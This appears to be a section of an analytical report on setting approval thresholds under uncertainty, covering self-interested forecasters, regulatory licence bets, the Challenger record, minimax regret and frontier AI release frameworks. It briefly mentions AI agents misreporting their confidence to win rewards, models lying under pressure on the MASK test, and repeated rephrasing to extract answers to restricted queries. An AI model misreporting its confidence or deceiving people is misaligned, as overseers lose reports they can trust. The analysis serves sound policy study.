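### Developers as forecasters

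These results assume that the expert has no other interest in the decision. A developer who reports on the risks of its own model usually gains from approval, and a small gain is enough to distort an ordinary score. Suppose the agency can check every outcome, even for refused candidates, and charges M times the Brier penalty. A developer who believes the risk is q, and gains B from approval, will report a figure just under the threshold t whenever

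(q − t)² < B/M.

If B is only a ten-thousandth of M, the developer will do this for every risk between 1% and 2%. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) studies the same conflict in AI agents that report their own confidence and need approval to earn a task's reward.

*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) considers how to pay experts who have a stake in the decision. Chen and colleagues describe Boutilier's solution as compensating experts for whatever they lose when the decision-maker chooses an action they like less, so that they are indifferent between the actions. For approvals, the agency would have to pay developers their lost profits after every refusal. It would need to know those profits, and the payments would encourage companies to submit products in the hope of a refusal.

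The agency could instead fine developers whose approved products turn out to be unsafe. A developer that gains B from approval and would pay a fine F will apply if it believes the risk is below B/F. To match a threshold of 1%, the fine must be 100 times the gain. If the company can pay only 20 times its gain before going bankrupt, it will apply whenever it believes the risk is below 5%. Even a company that can pay the full fine will apply at an actual risk of almost 5% if it honestly underestimates the risk by a factor of five.

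In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) propose that developers bet on test results, so that the regulator doesn't have to wait for harm. A developer pays an entry fee and chooses a licence, which pays out revenue, up to a maximum, according to how the model does in the regulator's tests. The regulator offers only licences whose expected payout is no more than the fee for any model that breaks the rules. A developer who knows its model breaks the rules therefore expects no profit and stays away, while a developer with a compliant model can find a licence worth buying.

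For example, suppose the rule is that fewer than 1% of answers may be harmful. A licence could start at the value of the fee, grow by 0.5% after each harmless answer and shrink by 49.5% after each harmful one. At a harm rate of exactly 1%, the gains and losses cancel on average. At a rate of 0.1%, the licence grows by 0.45% per answer on average, so its expected value after 500 answers would be about nine times the fee if there were no maximum. The licence works on the same principle as Cho and Sun's running score, but with the developer's money at stake.

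Singh and colleagues prove that a design of this kind can keep out all non-compliant developers and attract all compliant ones only under certain conditions. The most important is that no mixture of forbidden models may count as compliant. If a rule required equal average treatment of two groups, a developer could switch at random between two models, one biased towards each group, and the combined results would look fair. In a simulation, a regulator licensed an equal mixture of three forbidden patterns when it compared the developer's results with each pattern separately, but not when it also tested for mixtures.

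They also tested the design on image classifiers that identify birds. One classifier relied on the picture's background, which the rules prohibited, and training had made the other less dependent on it. With a fee of 15 and a maximum payout of 250, the second classifier's licence reached the maximum, and the first's did not earn back the fee.

The design assumes that developers know their own models better than the regulator does, that they care only about the fee and the payout, and that the tests resemble real use. A developer who wrongly believes that its model complies will still buy a licence. In the bird example, a model that doesn't comply has at most a 15/250, or 6%, chance of reaching the maximum payout, but that could be too high if most applicants are overconfident. A company that expects approval to raise its share price might also buy a licence even if it expects to lose money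 on the bet. And betting on test results does little to screen out harms too rare to show up in the tests.

### The Space Shuttle

Every launch of the American Space Shuttle needed approval from managers who were under pressure to keep to a schedule. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the breakup of the shuttle Challenger in January 1986, which killed its crew of seven. In an appendix to the commission's report, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The higher figures came from working engineers and the lowest from managers. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

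The two estimates lead to different decisions if losing a shuttle is between 99 and 99,999 times as bad as cancelling a safe flight. NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, and had flown 135 missions by the time it retired the shuttles in 2011. The table compares how well the two estimates predict the record at three points, assuming every flight had the same risk.

| Record | Probability at 1 in 100,000 | Probability at 1 in 100 | Likelihood ratio, engineers to managers |
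| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24 flights, no loss | 99.98% | 79% | 0.79 |
| 24 safe flights, then a loss | 0.001% | 0.79% | 786 |
| 135 flights, two losses | 0.00009% | 24% | 263,000 |

The first 24 flights slightly favoured the managers' estimate, but they barely helped to choose between two estimates that differed by a factor of 1,000. After the loss of Challenger, the full record favoured the engineers' estimate by a factor of 786. After the second loss, even someone who had started out 99.9% sure of the managers' estimate, and considered only these two, should have given the engineers' estimate odds of more than 250 to 1.

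The Space Shuttle's two losses in 135 flights are enough to reject 1 in 100,000 as the average risk, but they don't establish that the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 was right. A 95% confidence interval for the risk runs from about 0.2% to 5%. If the true figure were 1 in 50, the chance of exactly two losses would be 25%, slightly higher than at 1 in 100, so the record can't rule out that the engineers understated the risk by half. The risk also changed when NASA redesigned the booster rockets after the first accident, which makes the later flights imperfect evidence about an estimate made before the accident.

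The losses also don't show why the managers' figure was so low. Feynman suggested that they might have wanted to assure the government of NASA's success to protect its funding, or might sincerely have believed the number. A better scoring rule could have helped if they were protecting funding, but not if they believed the number.

The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at the booster manufacturer advised against flying because cold weather could stop the rubber seals from working. Their managers overruled them. If NASA had postponed the launch, the seven astronauts would have survived that day, but the record would have shown only a delay, and the managers could have continued to believe the warning was mistaken.

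## Setting the threshold when the probability may be wrong

Suppose a NASA official in 1985 thought that two estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle, the engineers' 1 in 100 and the managers' 1 in 100,000, were equally likely to be right. Her overall probability of a loss would have been their average, about 0.5%. Under the 99-to-1 rule she would have approved the launch, just as she would have if everyone had agreed on 0.5%. Many Bayesians conclude from such cases that doubt about a probability never matters in itself, because only the average enters the decision.

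### The argument for using only the mean

If the actual risk is q, the expected loss is qL from approving and 1 − q from refusing. Both are linear in q, so if q is uncertain with mean m, the expected losses are mL and 1 − m and do not depend on the spread around m. Malladi similarly finds that a regulator with a prior over a product's quality compares only its expected quality with that of the existing alternative.

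The mean can differ from the stated probability. Suppose a forecaster says 0.5%, and the agency thinks she is equally likely to be ten times too high or ten times too low. The mean of the two possible risks, 0.05% and 5%, is about 2.5%, so the agency should refuse. This is consistent with the argument, because the agency has recalibrated the forecast and then applied the usual threshold.

The argument requires a distribution over q that the agency can trust. If the forecaster's 0.5% is unreliable, an estimate of how unreliable it is may be no better. In the last example, giving the lower risk a 90% chance instead of 50% reduces the mean to 0.55%, and the agency should approve. The decision depends on odds that nobody has measured, a situation economists call ambiguity. A Bayesian in Savage's tradition would reply that the agency has to decide anyway, and that any consistent pattern of decisions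 amounts to using some mean.

Another assumption is that the total loss is proportional to the number of unsafe approvals. Suppose an agency is considering 100 AI models, and believes there is a 90% chance that they all have a risk of 0.1% and a 10% chance that they all have a risk of 5%. The mean risk is 0.59%, so if the agency approves them all, it expects 0.59 unsafe models, the same as if every risk were known to be 0.59%. But the chance of five or more unsafe models is 5.6%, compared with 0.03% if the risk were known. This difference matters if five unsafe models would do more than five times the harm of one. A Bayesian can include the extra harm in the calculation, but then needs the whole distribution of q and not only its mean.

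The argument also depends on the agency having to decide now. If it can investigate first, two candidates with the same mean may deserve different treatment, because an investigation is useful only if it might change the decision.

### Minimax regret with a bounded error

An agency without a trusted distribution may still be willing to say that a stated probability s is wrong by at most α. The actual frequency then lies between

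low = max(0, s − α) and high = min(1, s + α).

If this whole range is on one side of the approval threshold, the decision is easy. Otherwise either action could be a mistake. From the regret formula,

largest regret from approving = (1 + L)(high − t),

largest regret from refusing = (1 + L)(t − low).

Under minimax regret, the agency chooses the action with the smaller maximum regret, so it approves when the midpoint, (low + high)/2, is below t. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) traces this rule to Manski's 2018 study of whether doctors should monitor patients or treat them aggressively.

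If s is at least α, the midpoint is s and the usual rule applies. If s is less than α, the range stops at zero on one side, and the midpoint is (s + α)/2. The agency then approves when

s < 2t − α.

The table gives the results for the 99-to-1 rule, where t is 1%.

| Largest error, α | Approve if the stated probability is below | Largest possible regret per candidate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 points | 1% | 0.5 |
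| 1 point | 1% | 1 |
| 1.5 points | 0.5% | 1 |
| 1.8 points | 0.2% | 1 |
| more than 2 points | no approval | 1 |

If α exceeds 2 percentage points, even a stated probability of zero doesn't justify approval. The actual risk could still be above 2%, so approving could have a regret of more than 1 unit, which is the most that refusing can have. This limit on α is always 2t, so it is 10 points for a loss ratio of 19 and 0.2 points for a ratio of 999.

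Once α reaches 1 point, the rule's overall guarantee is no better than that of refusing everyone. The adjusted threshold is still useful for individual candidates. For example, with an α of 1.5 points and a stated probability of 0.2%, the largest possible regret is 0.7 units for approving and 1 unit for refusing.

*Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) describes a similar pattern in policy experiments. A planner who minimises maximum regret follows the results if they might be slightly unrepresentative. She chooses partly at random if the possible discrepancy is larger, and ignores the experiment if it is very large.

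### Thresholds for maximum and average error

Rothblum and Yona prove general results of this kind. In their example, doctors treat patients whose predicted risk is above a threshold, so "treat" corresponds to "refuse" here. They look for the threshold that minimizes worst-case regret over all populations and all forecasters whose calibration error is at most α. They measure regret against the best single threshold in hindsight.

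When α limits the MCE, the largest gap between stated probability and actual frequency, their theorem gives the thresholds in the table. The proof first shows that the worst case is a forecaster who gives everyone the same probability. If she used several probabilities, the total regret would be an average over the groups of people given each one, and an average can't exceed the regret in the worst group. The rest of the proof balances the two largest regrets, as above.

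When α limits the ECE, the average gap, the threshold changes only if t is below α. It is then

1 + α − α/t,

which reaches zero when α = t/(1 − t) = 1/L. With a loss ratio of 99, the threshold is still 1% when α is 1 point, but falls to 0.5% at 1.005 points and to zero at about 1.01 points. The largest tolerable error is therefore about 1 point for the ECE, half the limit for the MCE.

The limit is stricter because a small average error can include very large errors on a few candidates. Suppose a forecaster judges 1,000 candidates, gives 12 of them a zero probability of being unsafe, and correctly gives the rest a probability of 50%. If all 12 are unsafe, her ECE is 1.2 points. An agency that approves the 12 loses 1,188 units, or about 1.2 per candidate reviewed. That is more than the largest possible regret from refusing every candidate.

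In Rothblum and Yona's formal model, forecasters can state only multiples of some small step, and the ECE threshold stops at the lowest of these instead of reaching zero. A few candidates could then still be approved, but the calculation for the 12 unsafe candidates shows that refusing those few as well has a better worst case.

When the threshold is already high, the adjustment raises it instead. In the drug example, t was about 91% for pancreatic cancer. If the stated probability that a drug is useless could be wrong by 12 points, the MCE rule would raise the threshold to about 94%. If it could be wrong by more than 18 points, the rule would approve every drug. The rule favours whichever mistake carries the smaller loss, so for some drugs it makes approval easier, even though Rothblum and Yona call their thresholds conservative.

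### The brain-injury data

Rothblum and Yona tested their thresholds on data from two trials of tirilazad, a drug for traumatic brain injury. The trials had 2,159 patients, of whom 23% died within six months. A logistic regression trained on 80% of the patients predicted deaths fairly well, with a discrimination of about 0.8, and was well calibrated on the rest.

Rothblum and Yona first compared the two adjusted thresholds over 100 random splits of the data, setting α to the model's actual error on the test patients. The ECE threshold increased net benefit slightly on average. The MCE threshold often made decisions worse because it adjusted for the largest errors, which were at high predicted risks, where there were few patients. This adjustment changed decisions at low risks, where the model was useful. They therefore used the ECE threshold in the other tests.

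Rothblum and Yona next varied the share of patients used for training from 20% to 80%, and tried an α of 5, 10 and 20 points. With small training sets, the adjusted thresholds led to better decisions than the usual thresholds did. With larger sets, the model was better calibrated, and a high α substantially reduced net benefit. They conclude that α should match the miscalibration that users expect.

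The last test was on patients who had hypoxia, a lack of oxygen, before or at admission. The researchers trained a model without including hypoxia as an input. It was much less well calibrated for these patients than for the others, and at some thresholds doctors would have done better without it. Using the ECE threshold with an α of 20 points removed almost all of this harm.

Part of this success comes from no longer using the model at some thresholds. Under the ECE formula with an α of 20 points, the doctor treats practically everyone when the usual threshold is below about 17%, and no one when it is above about 83%. Recalibrating the model for hypoxia patients might have removed the harm while keeping more of the model's information, but that requires knowing in advance which subgroup has the problem.

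The tests provide reasonable evidence that adjusting the threshold can help when a model has little training data or is applied to an unfamiliar group. They provide little evidence about approvals at a threshold of 1%, because deaths were common in these trials and the researchers averaged the small-sample results over thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 100%.

### Partly calibrated forecasts

An agency may know something about the pattern of a forecaster's errors even if it can't limit their size. Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, start from guarantees of the form

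average of h(s) × (x − s) = 0,

where s is the stated probability, x is 1 if the candidate turns out unsafe and 0 otherwise, and h is a chosen function of s. If h is always 1, the formula requires the average stated probability to match the overall share of unsafe cases. If h is 1 for forecasts between 0.5% and 1% and 0 elsewhere, it requires them to match within that group. Requiring the formula to hold for every function h is the same as requiring full calibration.

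A set of guarantees about the forecasts is consistent with many calibration curves. Kiyani and colleagues choose the decision rule that minimizes the worst-case expected loss across those curves. If the only guarantee is that the forecasts are right on average, the best rule ignores the individual forecasts and acts on their average.

The assessor who labelled 1,000 AI models as low-risk or high-risk met this guarantee, with an average of 3.2%. Kiyani and colleagues' rule would therefore refuse all the models, and in that example refusing them all lost less than trusting her labels.

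A slightly stronger guarantee, called decision calibration, is enough to justify trusting the forecasts. A forecaster is decision-calibrated if her average stated probability matches the actual frequency both among the candidates that the usual rule approves and among those it refuses. Kiyani and colleagues prove that, under this condition, no other rule has a lower worst-case expected loss than the usual one.

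For approvals, the proof starts from the fact that the usual rule's loss depends on how many approved candidates and how many refused candidates are unsafe. Decision calibration fixes both numbers, so the rule has the same expected loss on every calibration curve consistent with the guarantee. One of those curves belongs to a fully calibrated forecaster, for whom no other rule based on the forecasts can do better. Any other such rule therefore has a worst-case expected loss at least as high as the usual rule's. Adding further guarantees doesn't change this conclusion, as long as the forecaster meets them exactly.

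Decision calibration can still leave errors inside a group. Suppose the agency approves equal numbers of candidates with stated probabilities of 0.5% and 0.9%, whose actual risks are 1.4% and 0%, respectively. The stated and actual risks both average 0.7%, so the guarantee holds, but each approval at a stated 0.5% has a regret of 0.4 units. An agency that knew only the averages would have no reason to refuse those candidates.

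The main attraction for an agency with one threshold is that it has to check only two averages. But one of them requires outcomes for refused candidates, and someone has to repeat the check if the threshold or the mix of candidates changes. If several agencies use the same forecasts, the forecaster can try to satisfy the guarantees for all their thresholds at once.

An agency that consults several calibrated forecasters also needs to know how their evidence is related. Suppose the base rate is 5%, and two calibrated forecasters each give a candidate a 2% risk. If they used the same evidence, the risk is 2% and the agency should refuse. If their evidence was independent among safe candidates and among unsafe ones, the combined risk is about 0.8% and it should approve. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026) finds that, in general, someone who guards against the worst possible relationship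 between calibrated forecasts can't do as well as a Bayesian who knows the actual relationship.

### Two regression experiments

Kiyani and colleagues tested their approach on two prediction tasks. In one, a bicycle-hire company used weather and calendar data to predict the number of riders and chose one of three capacity levels. In the other, an investor predicted house prices in California and chose one of three investment levels. The forecasts came from small neural networks trained to minimise squared error. Such training, if it runs to completion, automatically ensures that the errors are uncorrelated with the forecasts.

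The researchers compared a rule that trusts the forecasts with the robust rule for this guarantee. They tested both rules on ordinary test data, then changed the outcomes separately for each rule to do the most damage the guarantee allowed. The table gives the average payoff, so higher is better.

| Test conditions | Trusting rule, bicycles | Robust rule, bicycles | Trusting rule, housing | Robust rule, housing |
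| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary data | 0.474 | 0.463 | 0.216 | 0.207 |
| Worst case for the trusting rule | 0.393 | 0.412 | 0.155 | 0.166 |
| Worst case for the robust rule | 0.402 | 0.410 | 0.160 | 0.164 |

The robust rule's payoff was 2% lower than the trusting rule's on ordinary bicycle data and 4% lower on housing data. When the outcomes were worst for the trusting rule, the robust rule's payoff was 5% and 7% higher. The theory predicts these gains, so the experiment mostly confirms that the method works as designed on real forecasts. Nobody knows how often real conditions change this unfavourably. If the data were always either ordinary or the trusting rule's worst case, the worst case would need a probability of at least 37% for bicycles, or 45% for housing, for the robust rule to have the higher average payoff.

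Elkan recommended estimating the probability and then choosing the threshold. Dominitz and Manski show that this is sound when the forecasting model is correct, because the usual threshold then has no regret in very large samples, whatever the losses. If the model has the wrong form, choosing the model and the threshold together can give a smaller maximum regret.

They calculated the maximum regret of several common models for patients with a characteristic that took four values. When the true risks could be anything, models of the wrong form did much worse than the correct one. When the risk could only rise with the characteristic, the wrong models' maximum regret was often close to zero if the threshold suited the model. More data sometimes made a bad combination of model and threshold worse, because random errors in small samples occasionally put predictions on the correct side of the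 threshold.

### Ranges of probability and worst-case loss

Kiyani and colleagues' rule minimises the worst expected loss, not the largest regret. Economists usually trace the worst-case rule to *Maxmin expected utility with non-unique prior* (1989), by Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler. They considered someone who holds a set of probability distributions instead of one, and weakened Savage's axioms so that she could dislike ambiguity. They proved that a person whose preferences satisfy the weaker axioms acts as though she judged every option by its lowest expected utility over the set.

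For approvals, the set could be a range of probabilities. If a forecaster says 0.5% and could be wrong by up to 1 percentage point, the actual risk is between 0% and 1.5%.

| | Loss if the risk is 0% | Loss if the risk is 1.5% | Worst expected loss | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approve | 0 | 1.485 | 1.485 | 0.5 |
| Refuse | 1 | 0.985 | 1 | 1 |

If the risk could be anywhere from 0% to 1.5%, an agency that minimises the worst expected loss refuses, because approving at 1.5% has a higher expected loss than refusing at 0%. An agency that minimises the largest regret compares the two actions at the same risk. It approves, because refusing would save only half a unit at 1.5%, while approving would save a full unit at 0%. When the range starts at zero, the worst-case rule approves only if the top of the range is below about 1%, while minimax regret allows nearly 2%.

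The worst-case rule also depends on how the agency records its losses. Suppose an official counts a refused unsafe candidate as a gain of 99, for a disaster averted, and an approved unsafe candidate as 0. Approving an unsafe candidate is still 99 units worse than refusing it, so the expected-loss rule and minimax regret give the same decisions as before. But the worst loss from approving is now 0 and the worst from refusing is still 1, so the worst-case rule approves. Its defenders can fairly answer that only one of the two tables describes how well off people actually are, but the agency then has to compare welfare between the safe and unsafe states, which the other two rules don't require.

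Malladi mentions a 1981 White House directive that told federal agencies to evaluate decisions by "reasonable projections of the worst possible consequences". In his model, a regulator who follows the worst-case rule approves a product only if it can't be worse than the existing alternative.

Many economists find this too pessimistic. *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (2021) cites Manski's complaint that the rule can lead to pathological decisions, and prefers minimax regret when it is hard to specify a prior. Che, Li and Luo (2026), in *Learning Against Nature*, point out that if a test might be uninformative, someone who prepares for the worst will assume it is and ignore its results.

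Someone who minimises maximum regret responds more to such a test. Che and colleagues consider a person who starts from a 50% probability and sees one result from a test whose accuracy could be anywhere from 50%, which is no better than a coin toss, to 100%. To minimise the largest expected squared distance between her belief and the one she would hold if she knew the test's accuracy, she should move to 75%. Because of this caution, her error shrinks towards zero much more slowly as results accumulate from an informative test than it would if she knew the test's accuracy.

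Manski also considers planners who can divide people between two treatments. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) gives his formula for the division that minimises maximum regret. In the example with a risk between 0% and 1.5%, the formula gives full approval in two-thirds of the market and refusal in the rest. The largest regret is then a third of a unit, compared with half a unit for approving everywhere. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) reports that, under ambiguity, ruling out such divisions always increases the minimum achievable regret.

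A Bayesian would see no point in the division, because it can't have a lower expected loss than the better of the two actions.

### Deferring the decision

Engineers have long given machines a third option, leaving the decision to a person, which C. K. Chow analysed in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). A machine that reads printed characters can guess an unclear character or reject it for a person to read. If each rejection carries a fixed loss, the machine should reject a character whenever the expected loss from its best guess is higher.

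Suppose that deferring an approval decision always leads to the right decision in the end but adds a loss of 0.3 units. Under the 99-to-1 rule, deferring then has the lowest expected loss when the probability of being unsafe is between about 0.3% and 70%. Approving at once is better below that range, and refusing is better above it.

*Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it* (Porcedda, 2026) combines deferral with a range of probabilities. In an invented example, an automated agent can accept a claim, such as "this transaction is legitimate", reject it, or defer to a person. A wrong decision carries a loss of 100, and deferring carries a loss of 45. The agent's model gives a 63.2% probability that the claim is true, so the agent accepts it. After recalibration the probability is 40%, so the agent rejects it. If the agent instead uses a range of 40% to 76.7%, the worst expected loss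 is 60 for accepting and 76.7 for rejecting. Both exceed 45, so the agent defers.

A wide range of probabilities isn't always a reason to defer. Under minimax regret, the agent would make yet another decision and accept the claim, because the largest regret is 20 for accepting, 21.7 for deferring and 53.4 for rejecting.

Deferring a decision seldom settles the question completely, so its benefit depends on what the agency might learn. Hullman and colleagues define the value of information as the expected loss of the best decision without it, minus the expected loss when the decision-maker can act on it. Suppose the agency can investigate one of the earlier AI models, which has a 90% chance of a 0.1% risk and a 10% chance of a 5% risk, before deciding.

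| Choice | Expected loss |
| --- | --- |
| Refuse now | 0.994 |
| Approve now | 0.584 |
| Investigate, with a 90% chance of identifying the risk correctly | 0.305 |
| Investigate, and identify the risk with certainty | 0.184 |

A perfect investigation is worth 0.4 units, because the agency would approve at a risk of 0.1% and refuse at 5%. The imperfect one is worth about 0.28 units. If the delay and extra tests add 0.2 units of loss, either investigation is worthwhile, even though the best immediate decision is to approve. If the model's risk were known to be 0.59%, investigating would be worthless. The expected loss from immediate approval is the same in both cases, so this is an exception to the claim that only the mean matters.

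An overconfident agency will test too little. If it puts the chance of the higher risk at 2% when 10% would be accurate, it values the perfect investigation at 0.08 units instead of 0.4. Because the investigation costs 0.2 units, the agency would approve immediately when it should investigate. The probabilities in the value-of-information formula therefore need as much scrutiny as the probability in the approval rule.

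Agencies also delay for reasons unrelated to learning. Malladi quotes Henry Miller, a former FDA scientist whose team was ready to recommend a new type of insulin after four months. His supervisor refused to move so quickly, because people would accuse the agency of rushing if anything went wrong. Malladi explains such delays in the same way as partial approval. They may reduce the regulator's own largest regret, but patients who need the drug have to wait.

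### The choice of α

One objection to robust rules is that they replace an uncertain probability with an equally uncertain α. If the stated probability is 0.3%, the MCE rule approves the candidate when α is 1.5 percentage points and refuses it when α is 1.8. Few agencies could estimate a forecaster's largest error precisely enough to choose between those figures.

One reply is that α describes a forecaster's errors over many cases, so an agency can estimate it from her record. By the rule of three, the agency would need about 200 candidates with a stated probability of 0.5%, and no failures among them, to show that their actual risk is at most 1.5%. Collecting that many cases is feasible for medical scores but much harder for a new technology.

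The result can also depend on how the agency measures α. If the agency set α to the measured ECE of 3.9 points in the earlier example, it would refuse every candidate, even though that forecaster was perfectly calibrated. It would do better to estimate α from forecasts grouped near the threshold and allow for sampling error.

As with the break-even base rate, an agency can report the largest α at which it would still approve, instead of choosing a single value. For a stated probability s below t, this is 2t − s under the MCE rule, or 1.7 points for a candidate at 0.3%. Using the usual threshold also requires an assumption about the error, since that threshold is the minimax-regret choice only if the error is at most 1 point.

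These replies don't fully answer a Bayesian, who will object that α treats a remote possibility like a likely one. Suppose a forecaster says 0.1%, and there is a 99% chance that this is right and a 1% chance that the actual risk is 3%. The mean risk is 0.13%, so the expected loss is 0.13 units from approving and almost 1 unit from refusing. But α has to be 2.9 percentage points to cover both possibilities, and the robust rule then refuses. The agency could choose an α that it expects to be large enough 95% of the time, but it would have to justify the 95%.

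The form of the error matters as well as its size. Rothblum and Yona's α is a number of percentage points, which is a crude way to describe errors in very small probabilities. If a forecaster could be wrong by up to 2.5 points, minimax regret refuses a candidate with a stated probability of 0.1%. If she could be wrong by a factor of up to five, the actual risk is at most 0.5%, and the agency can approve without regret. With a possible error of a factor k in either direction, the midpoint rule approves when

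s < 2t / (k + 1/k),

which is about 0.38% for a factor of five and 0.2% for a factor of ten. Under this version, some stated probabilities always remain low enough for approval. An agency can justify using it only if the forecaster's lowest probabilities have proved accurate to within that factor, which takes far more past cases to establish at 0.1% than at 10%.

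## Release decisions for frontier AI models

The companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, publish documents on how they decide whether a model is safe enough to release. The approval rule seems well suited to these decisions because releasing a dangerous model and withholding a useful one can both cause large losses. But as far as the published criteria show, no developer compares a numerical probability that its model is unsafe with a threshold.

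### What the developers publish

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. No developer defined the risk it would accept as a combination of severity and probability, though some specified severity. OpenAI counted harm as severe if it killed or badly injured thousands of people or caused hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. xAI set its threshold at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. Those figures could go into a loss table, but neither company gave the probability of such harm it would tolerate.

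The law doesn't require a probability either. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for risk estimates, but these can be words such as "moderate" as well as numerical ranges, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026). California could more easily enforce a framework that stated a probability than one that promised to keep risk "low", because violations of the vaguer promise would be harder to prove.

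The published criteria describe capabilities, measured rates or overall judgments. In each case, applying the approval rule would require more information, as well as the losses from wrongly approving a model and from wrongly rejecting one.

| Criterion | Example | What it describes | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability threshold | OpenAI's "High" level for cyberattacks | what the model can do | the probability of serious harm after release |
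| Measured rate | xAI's limit of 1 in 20 on restricted queries | how often the model misbehaves in a test | the rate in real use that counts as unsafe, and the probability that the model exceeds it |
| Verbal rating | Anthropic's "very low" and "low" | the developer's judgment of the risk | a number, and an event that either happens or doesn't by a given date |

### Capability thresholds

Developers promise stronger safeguards for models that reach a capability threshold. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) compare how three companies word these thresholds. OpenAI's "High" level covers models that can automate complete cyberattacks on "reasonably hardened targets". Google DeepMind's threshold is closer to an expected loss, since it refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", but it has no figure for the harm or its probability. Anthropic dropped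 its cyber category in February 2026. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since issued newer versions of the frameworks compared in the paper.

A few thresholds are numerical. OpenAI has one for AI that speeds up AI research, which applies if a generation's worth of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months. Anterola and colleagues turn this into a test for all companies, which is met when progress runs at five times the earlier trend for at least three months. They calculate that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached 2.7 times the trend. The test measures speed, and nobody has worked out how probable a disaster would be at five times the trend.

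Developers sometimes can't tell whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as "High" for biological risk although the company did "not have definitive evidence" that the model had reached that level. In effect, OpenAI applied an approval rule that required safeguards even at a low probability that the model had the capability. If OpenAI thought wrongly omitting the safeguards was 19 times as bad as wrongly adding them, it should have added them at any probability above 5%. It did not publish the ratio or the probability.

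The meaning of a threshold can also change, and no one can check a forecast that a model will cross a threshold if the company can decide afterwards what the threshold meant. In the system card it published with Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic wrote that "many models already" give significant help with novel biological and chemical weapons if one reads its threshold literally. It considered that reading too literal and said it would probably revise the wording.

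The same evidence can have different consequences at different companies. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in two of ten runs. OpenAI classified the model as "High" and added safeguards. Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten runs but triggered no cyber threshold, because Anthropic no longer had one. Anthropic still took the precaution of restricting the model to selected partners at first.

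Stelling and colleagues also found that OpenAI and Anthropic allowed themselves to judge risk relative to their competitors. Anthropic wrote that it might lower its requirements if another company had already developed dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's own model would then add little risk. This reasoning is correct for a single developer, since the loss from approving a model is only the extra harm that approval causes. But if two developers reason this way, each release makes the other look less harmful, and neither developer counts the harm they do together.

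### Limits on measured rates

xAI (2025) included quantitative thresholds in the risk management framework it published in August 2025. A blog post, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, quotes two of them. The company would deploy a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, and if it was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. Stelling and colleagues report that no developer had set a measurable limit for its safeguards, which is hard to reconcile with the 1-in-20 limit unless they scored a different version.

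An outsider could check the first limit, so the post is too harsh when it includes that one among the limits it calls "near-meaningless". But a 5% answer rate offers little protection against a persistent user. If every rephrasing of a forbidden question had an independent 5% chance of success, a user would have a better than even chance of getting an answer within 14 attempts and a 90% chance within 45. Real attempts are not independent, so the true numbers could be much higher or lower.

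The criticism of the second limit is stronger. A model could lie in 49% of the test cases and still pass. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* also objects that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment", in which a model pursues dangerous aims of its own. The post reports that xAI dismissed concerns about one model's MASK results because the model was meant for programming, although the framework made no exception for particular uses.

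If "unsafe" is defined as answering more than a certain share of restricted queries, test results can be used to calculate the probability that the approval rule needs. Suppose the limit is 5%, and xAI tested a model on 500 independent restricted queries and it answered 15 of them, or 3%. If every true rate was equally likely beforehand, the probability that the true rate is above 5% is still about 2%. The measured rate is below the limit, but the 99-to-1 rule would refuse the model because 2% is above the rule's 1% threshold. This probability applies only to queries like those in the test. To estimate harm, xAI would also need to know how many people make such requests, how often they try again, and what they do with the answers.

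xAI (2026) published a new framework on 30 June 2026. It still concentrates on how individual models behave, and sorts the behaviours into potential for abuse, worrying tendencies such as deceiving users, and capabilities with both harmless and harmful uses. The step from behaviour to the probability of harm is the same as before.

### Ratings in words

Anthropic's system cards use verbal ratings of risk, which were "very low" for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and "low" for Opus 5.5 in September. If both refer to the same kind of harm, the company thinks the risk has risen, but readers can't tell by how much. Under the 99-to-1 rule, a reader who takes the words to mean 0.1% and 0.8% would approve both models, while one who takes them to mean 0.5% and 2% would approve only the first.

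A developer releases only a few models a year, so it may change what it means by "low" before there are enough outcomes to estimate what probability the word corresponds to.

### An expected-harm model for cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues also estimate the harm from releasing a model directly, without first deciding whether the model counts as unsafe. They divide cybercrime into ten pathways, such as phishing and ransomware attacks on large companies. For each pathway,

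expected harm = attacks per year × probability of success × harm per successful attack.

To find out how much harm a model adds, they estimate how many extra attacks it makes possible, then multiply by the success rate of those attacks and the harm from each success. For ransomware against large companies, they start from 50,000 attempts a year and $4 million of harm per success. They assume that a model like Claude Mythos Preview adds 10%, or 5,000 attempts, and that 60% of these succeed, the same share as in the simulated network attack. The added harm is

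5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million = $12 billion a year.

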